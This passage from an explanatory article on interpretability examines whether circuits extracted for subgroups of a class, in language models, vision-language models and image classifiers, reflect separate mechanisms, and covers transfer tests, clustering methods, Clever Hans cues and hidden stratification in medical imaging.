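A second natural task gave similar results. The models had to choose "is" or "are" to match a subject, with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. Transfer efficiency across the three length-matched bands was 94% to 99%, and circuits from different bands were about as similar to each other as circuits extracted repeatedly from one band. Circuits had a statistically reliable advantage on their own band in only one of the five models, where it was 1.9 percentage points.

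Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one family of models, two tasks and one kind of variation. ACDC keeps or removes each connection at all positions in the prompt at once, so they could not test whether different bands use the same connection at different positions, or use different features inside the same component. They don't claim to have shown that the models contain several independent pathways. Testing that would require ablating the alternative circuits in the full model.

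### Variants of a task that do not transfer

Other kinds of variation do produce circuits that fail to transfer. Rai and colleagues, who had combined two tasks in one circuit, also looked for different mechanisms within a task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, the grammar or the subject matter. In one task, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". Its variants include sentences with three people or with letters instead of names.

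They extracted a circuit from 600 prompts of each variant and tested it on 200 prompts of another. Across three models, this gave 136 pairs of variants:

| Outcome | Pairs | Median Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| One circuit transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither circuit transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

The seven pairs in the last row are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Four come from the task with names and three from the task of recalling which object is in which box. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as a failure only if the loss exceeded the variation from resampling the test prompts. That variation doesn't include differences between repeated extractions, but those differences barely affected accuracy in the copying task.

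Similarity was a poor guide to transfer. It was about the same whether one or both circuits in a pair transferred. Pairs in which neither transferred had a higher median similarity than circuits from different bands in the 1.4B Pythia model, even though the Pythia circuits mostly transferred well. The two studies used different extraction methods, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't support a general similarity cut-off below which two circuits count as different mechanisms.

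Some of the variation was gradual. In one model, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The circuits for two positions became steadily less similar, and transferred less well to each other's questions, the further apart the positions were. This looks more like one mechanism that changes gradually with position than eight separate mechanisms.

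Rai and colleagues then tried to find the groups without using the variant labels for individual prompts. Their method, Data-driven Circuit Discovery, groups the prompts before extracting any circuits:

1. Calculate an attribution score for each connection on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Reduce these lists of marks to 20 dimensions and cluster them with k-means.
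4. Extract a separate circuit from each cluster.

For variants of one task, they set the number of clusters to the known number of variants, because the gap statistic gave too many. In the seven pairs without transfer, the clusters separated the variants well. Clusters dominated by one variant contained all the prompts from the task with names and 87% to 99% of those from the box task, compared with 50% for random groups.

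The circuits extracted from these clusters gave a less clear result. In four of the seven pairs, the circuits formed two blocks that worked for different variants. A fifth pair showed a weaker form of this pattern. Circuits from random groups also showed a boundary in two of the seven pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters did not consistently produce more structure than random groups.

Clustering by attribution works best when the mechanisms are already easy to tell apart. It can also return too many groups. For a mixture of two tasks in GPT-2, it produced seven clusters when the number was chosen automatically. Each cluster contained prompts from only one task, but several circuits worked for the same prompts. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the clusters as hypotheses and test them by measuring faithfulness.

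### Different signals in the same component

A single connection can also carry different information for different inputs. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the task with names. For each attention head in a circuit, their method finds the earlier components that made the head attend to a particular word. It also records the direction, which they call a signal, in which each component's output influenced the head.

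Clustering the circuits by the Jaccard similarity of their connections and signals produced two families in GPT-2. One family came from prompts in which the correct name comes first, as in "Mary and John … John gave", and the other from prompts in which it comes second. In the 160M Pythia model, the circuits formed smaller clusters according to the wording of the prompt.

The two GPT-2 families share an attention head that moves the correct name to the output, but the head receives different signals in each. The signals mark the correct name as the second item in a pair when it comes second, and carry more general cues about sentence structure when it comes first. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

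The division into families is based on structure alone. Franco and colleagues ablated some of the signals and found that this often affected performance on the task. But Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one family works on prompts from the other. Franco and colleagues' method removes signals one by one until a head stops attending to a word, so if several signals are redundant, a small difference between prompts could determine which ones the method selects. The families could therefore be a case of phantom specialization.

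The evidence from the copying task has a gap. If the same attention head receives different signals from two groups of inputs, circuits made of whole components will look identical for both groups and will transfer between them. An image classifier could likewise use one channel in different ways for two subgroups, so a researcher may need to test directions within a component as well as the component itself.

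### Pictures and text

In the study closest to image recognition, *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three vision-language models five tasks, each in a picture form and a text form. In one task, the model counts the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. The researchers extracted a circuit for each form and divided it into three parts, which process the data (the picture or list), the question, and the final position, where the model answers.

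On average, the two circuits shared only 18% of their components. Nikankin and colleagues then swapped one part at a time between the circuits and measured how each swap affected faithfulness. The overlap figures below are corrected for chance overlap.

| Part of the circuit | Overlap | Result of swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Data | close to 0% | no better than random components |
| Question | 12% | faithfulness remains high |
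| Answer | 38% | faithfulness remains high |

The parts that process the question clearly do the same job with different structures, since they share few components yet each can replace the other. The parts that process the data differ in both structure and function. Together, these parts resemble network A with the unit S, where separate early mechanisms lead to a common later stage.

A further experiment suggests that the difference affects performance. In later layers, the activations for a picture become more similar to those for the matching text. When Nikankin and colleagues copied the later picture activations back into earlier layers, average accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 percentage points, about a third of the gap between pictures and text.

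Pictures and lists of words are much less alike than two photographs of flamingos, and they reach the language part of the model in different ways. They also take up different positions, so the researchers had to ignore position when they swapped the data parts, which could have contributed to the failure. The study shows that one answer can depend on different early mechanisms, but its two kinds of input differ more than most subgroups of an image class do.

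### A test for sub-circuits in a class

Showing that an image class has several sub-circuits requires more evidence than a difference in structure. The steps below combine the controls from these studies with the definition of a sub-circuit.

1. Choose the subgroups before extracting any circuits, using labels such as those in CelebA. If there are no labels, find clusters in half of the images and run the remaining steps on the other half.
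2. Match the subgroups for number of images and, as far as possible, for how far the correct logit exceeds its strongest rival. Otherwise the same damage could cause errors in only one subgroup.
3. Extract at least three circuits from each subgroup, using different images but the same settings, and keep the connections that appear in most of them. For language models with a billion or more parameters, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least five extractions.
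4. Repeat the extraction on random halves of the class. Circuits from different subgroups should be less similar than circuits from random halves or from repeated samples of one subgroup.
5. Fill in the transfer matrix on new images, with circuits of equal size and only the selected connections kept. Include images of other classes, so that a circuit that labels everything "seven" doesn't pass.
6. In the full network, ablate the connections found only in one subgroup's circuits. The logit should fall substantially for that subgroup and very little for the rest of the class. Then do the same for the other subgroup.
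7. Repeat the transfer and ablation tests with another replacement value and another extraction method.
8. Apply the whole procedure to one network trained to use two known mechanisms and to another with only one, to check that it can tell them apart.

Extracting the 75 circuits for the copying task took about 736 hours of GPU computing, so a small digit classifier would be a practical place to start. The ablation in step 6 is the decisive test because it directly applies the definition of a sub-circuit.

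## What follows for explaining and checking a network

Most people who explain or check a classifier will rely on averages over a class rather than run the full test for sub-circuits. Network A shows that these averages can hide differences within the class.

Suppose 80% of the sevens in a sample are plain and 20% are crossed. Across the sample, ablating P lowers the logit by 0.8 on average, and ablating X lowers it by 0.2. A researcher who keeps only the units with an average effect above 0.3 gets a class circuit containing P alone. It recognises 80% of the sevens but none of the crossed ones.

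The usual faithfulness score does not show that the circuit is perfect for one subgroup and useless for the other. If every rival digit has a logit of 0, the average gap is 1 in the full network, 0.8 in the circuit and 0 with nothing kept, so the score is 0.8, which meets the usual target.

If the full network's gap is the same for every subgroup, and so is the gap with nothing kept, the class score is a weighted average:

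f = Σ s_g f_g

where s_g is subgroup g's share of the class and f_g is the circuit's score on it. A class score of 0.95 is therefore compatible with a score of 0 on a subgroup that makes up 5% of the class. The remedy is to report a score for each subgroup. Without subgroup labels, a researcher can still plot the scores of individual images. The circuit {P} scores 1 on four sevens in five and 0 on the fifth, whereas a circuit that loses a fifth of the logit on every seven scores 0.8 throughout.

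### Pictures that represent a class

Activation maximisation, a common way to illustrate a class, starts from a random image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the class's logit. It produces a single picture, even when the class has several typical appearances.

In network A, the logit for a seven doesn't depend on the length of its crossbar. A seven with half a crossbar therefore gets the same logit as a plain or a crossed one, although it resembles neither. Network B gives the same logits, so a blended picture like this doesn't show whether a network has one mechanism or two.

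Photographs leave more room for blending, because different parts of the picture can develop towards different appearances. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, suspected that this was why earlier pictures mixed colours and repeated fragments of objects. The logit for "bell pepper" is high for red, green and yellow peppers, and nothing in the procedure specifies which to draw. Their method makes a separate picture for each appearance, or facet:

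1. Record the activations of the roughly 1,300 training images of a class in the last layer before the logits.
2. Reduce them to 50 dimensions with principal component analysis, then to two with t-SNE.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means.
4. Average the 15 images nearest to the centre of each cluster.
5. Start activation maximisation from that average instead of a random image.

For an early ImageNet network, this method produced separate pictures of red, green and yellow peppers. The "grocery store" pictures included rows of produce, a cashier and a shopfront seen from the car park. The network labelled some of the produce pictures "custard apple" or "fig" with more confidence than "grocery store".

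Blending can happen, but it does not always. When Nguyen and colleagues started from a mixture of two photographs with different appearances, the procedure usually produced one appearance or the other. Some appearances never emerged. For example, starting from images of stuffed or cut-open peppers produced whole peppers, perhaps because whole peppers are more common or because the network had not learned to associate the stuffing with the class.

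The ten pictures help describe what can raise the logit, but they don't show how many mechanisms the network has. The researchers set the number of clusters by hand and left the true number of facets open. Different starting images could also lead to different pictures in a network with one mechanism, as they could in network B.

### Finding the wrong cue in part of a class

A class average can also hide a misleading cue that affects only some images. To find such cues, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, developed spectral relevance analysis. It works as follows:

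1. Use LRP to make a heatmap for each image, showing how relevant each pixel was to the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size.
3. Apply spectral clustering, which links similar heatmaps in a graph and separates parts of the graph that have few links between them.
4. Examine the eigenvalues, a series of numbers calculated from the graph. A large jump between one and the next indicates well-separated clusters.

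They applied the method to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Its horse images formed four clusters. The relevant pixels showed a horse and rider in one cluster, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and a source tag in the remaining two. The source tag is a line of text that appears on about a fifth of the horse photographs. One of the source-tag clusters contained portrait-format photographs and the other contained landscape-format ones.

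The researchers edited images to confirm that the classifier used the tag as a cue. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's response to horses, and adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".

Finding the tag in two clusters makes little difference to an audit, but it complicates a count of mechanisms because the split may come from the shape of the photographs. After shrinking, the same tag would cover different pixels in portrait and landscape images, so a single tag detector could produce both clusters.

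This classifier was a Fisher vector model, which summarises the statistics of small image patches, rather than a neural network. A neural network tested on the same class relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected its output. But the method revealed a different flaw in that network. To recognise some aeroplanes, the network relied on the artificial padding around the picture, which usually continued a plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this flaw when they inspected heatmaps by hand.

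### Hidden subgroups in medical images

In medicine, the subgroup that matters most can be one the labels don't record. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) calls this hidden stratification. Its main example is a network that detects pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall, in chest X-rays. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube easy to see on an X-ray. Patients with a drain are already being treated, but an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

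A radiologist who reviewed the network's errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no drain. The researchers measured performance with the AUC, the probability that the network gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain.

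They also tested whether clustering could find such subgroups without a radiologist. They applied k-means to the test images of each class, using the network's activations just before softmax and 2 to 5 clusters. For each number of clusters, they took the two clusters of more than 100 images whose error rates differed most. From these pairs, they selected the pair whose centres were furthest apart. The table shows how common each known subgroup was in the resulting clusters.

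| Class | Subgroup | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster | Share of class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | chest drain | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| Large carnivores (CIFAR-100) | bears | 36% | 6% | 20% |
| Outdoor scenes (CIFAR-100) | forests | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| Abnormal bone or joint X-rays (MURA) | metal implants | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| Abnormal bone or joint X-rays (MURA) | degenerative joint disease | 12% | 8% | 43% |

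Oakden-Rayner and colleagues don't report the clusters' error rates, so the table shows only that the subgroups were unevenly distributed between the clusters. For pneumothorax, the difference is large enough to draw a reviewer's attention to the drains. But the high-error cluster probably left out most of the dangerous cases, those without a drain. If the two clusters together contained the whole class, the high-error one would hold about 6% of the class and only a quarter of the dangerous cases.

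The method failed on MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". The network's AUC was 0.98 for metal implants but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, yet each condition made up a similar share of both clusters the procedure selected. Both clusters also contained far less joint disease than the class as a whole, which suggests that most of those cases lay in other clusters. A large gap in performance can therefore exist without appearing in the selected clusters.

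### Searching for weak subgroups

More recent work uses features from a separate network to look for subgroups on which a classifier performs poorly. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) combined CLIP features with the probabilities predicted by the classifier under test, then fitted a Gaussian mixture with 15 subgroups without using the correct labels. The mixture was fitted on one set of images, and accuracy was measured on another.

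One test of the method used chest X-rays with two artificial marks, each added more often to X-rays showing an enlarged heart. One mark was treated as known and the other, a hospital tag, as hidden. Comparing images with and without the known mark did not reveal the much larger gaps in accuracy caused by the tag. The subgroups found by the method reproduced these gaps, although it was given no information about which images had the tag.

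On unmodified chest X-rays, the method found some subgroups with accuracy below 60%, while most had around 90%. Dividing the patients by recorded attributes such as age, sex and other illnesses revealed no gaps of this size. But the method's subgroups matched those attributes poorly, so someone still has to work out what the images in each weak subgroup have in common.

The network was only 5% accurate on one subgroup of skin lesion photographs. The subgroup contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so the network must have labelled at least 680 of the benign lesions malignant. This may be partly because the method gave the network's predictions a large weight in the clustering. Malignant lesions are rare, so a cluster of images that the network labelled malignant will consist mainly of false alarms. Bissoto and colleagues have good evidence that the method finds errors, but a cluster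 of errors doesn't necessarily have one visual cause.

The worst of many subgroups also scores low partly by chance. If a network were 90% accurate on each of 15 subgroups and a researcher tested 50 images from each, the lowest score would typically be about 83%. A low-scoring subgroup therefore needs a second test on new images.

Like GEORGE's clusters of BiT activations, these subgroups come from a separate network's features, so they can't serve as evidence of sub-circuits.

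### When subgroup performance matters on its own

An undetected pneumothorax endangers the patient whether the network uses one circuit or two. The gap in performance could arise because the network has a separate circuit for chest drains, or because a single unit adds up evidence from the lung and the drain, as W does for the parts of a seven. An audit can report the gap without determining which explanation is correct.

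Poor performance also has causes unrelated to separate circuits, such as too few training examples or wrong labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues removed 75% of the dolphins from the training images of a network that recognised marine mammals as one class. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on the whole class fell only from 69% to 65%. Assigning wrong labels to a quarter of the dolphins reduced accuracy on them to 73%.

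For this reason, *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (2022) advises developers to evaluate each relevant subset separately, and describes this as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

Subgroups can overlap, so comparing them one at a time may suggest the wrong cause. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) examines networks that classify regions of mammograms and considers several patient and image characteristics together. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, still increased the risk of a missed abnormality after adjustment for breast density, race and age. Neither density nor race was significantly associated with missed abnormalities.

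### Flagging unusual inputs

Grouping a class's images by what contributed to each decision, as Dreyer and colleagues did with their flamingo prototypes, can also help detect inputs unlike the training data. If the relevance of the units for a new image is far from every prototype of the predicted class, the system can issue a warning.

They tested this on networks trained to recognise 200 bird species, using images of rooms, landscapes, textures and objects as unfamiliar inputs. The average AUC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images was 0.98, against 0.92 for a method based on the network's highest softmax probability. But on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the method did slightly worse than Energy, an existing method that uses all the logits.

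Closely related classes were harder to separate. When the unfamiliar images came from other animals of the same family, the AUC was 0.71 for a VGG network, 0.79 for a ResNet and 0.83 for EfficientNet. Using more prototypes per class improved the AUC. Dividing a class into smaller groups can therefore help detect unfamiliar images even if the groups share a mechanism.

The method can miss an unfamiliar input that contains a cue the network has wrongly learned. For example, the method accepted one blurry image as a normal "Windsor tie" because many training photographs of ties were also blurry.

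*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a network that finds cars in drone photographs of floods. With four prototypes, the groups were white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars, which made up 11% of the training examples. The relevance scores came from near the start of the network, which may explain why colour was prominent.

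In one case, the network mistook a roof window for a white car. The method flagged the detection because units that respond to the side windows of white vehicles contributed more than usual. Heydari and colleagues present their work as a pilot study with examples. They give no rate of correct warnings or false alarms, so this case shows only that the method can work.

### Edits that affect only one route

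The number of circuits matters more when someone wants to change the network. Suppose a rival digit has a logit of 1.5 on every seven, so networks A and B mislabel them all. Doubling P's outgoing weight in network A raises the seven logit from 1 to 2 on plain sevens, which corrects them, but leaves it at 1 on crossed sevens. Doubling U's outgoing weight in network B corrects both kinds.

Ablating one unit may not remove an unwanted cue if other units also detect it. Suppose a network had learned to recognise horses by their source tags, with one unit for tags in portrait photographs and another for tags in landscape ones. A developer who ablated the portrait unit would see fewer tagged cars labelled "horse" and might consider the problem solved, but tagged cars in landscape photographs would still be mislabelled. If either unit alone could produce the error on every tagged image, ablating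 one might change no labels.

This is an inference from toy networks, and no one has yet tested it directly on the subgroups of an image class. A CIFAR-10 network still recognised some birds without its extracted "bird" circuit, which also supports the inference.

Removing a cue also doesn't teach the network to detect the cases it misses. If a developer ablated the units that respond to chest drains, the pneumothorax network might produce fewer false alarms for patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax. The ablation would not make it better at detecting untreated cases, which might require more training examples without drains.

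After any edit, a developer should test each subgroup separately, including those the edit was not meant to affect. The tests should also include images that combine the cue with another class, such as cars with source tags.

### The cost of splitting a class

When a class has only one mechanism, reporting several circuits for it creates duplicates to inspect. In network B, separate circuits for plain and crossed sevens would both be {U}. Ten explanations for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would mean 10,000 to inspect, and many might repeat one another.

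In a real network, it would be hard to notice that subgroups of a class share one circuit, because extraction rarely returns exactly the same circuit twice. Splitting the class also leaves fewer images for each extraction, and smaller samples give less consistent circuits. A researcher with 128 photographs of flamingos, for example, would have only 32 for each of four subgroups. The four extracted circuits could then differ even if the network uses one circuit for all flamingos, and a reader might mistake them for four ways of recognising the bird.

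Separate explanations are justified if transfer or ablation tests show a clear difference between the subgroups. Otherwise, a single circuit with a separate accuracy figure for each subgroup gives the same information and is easier to check.
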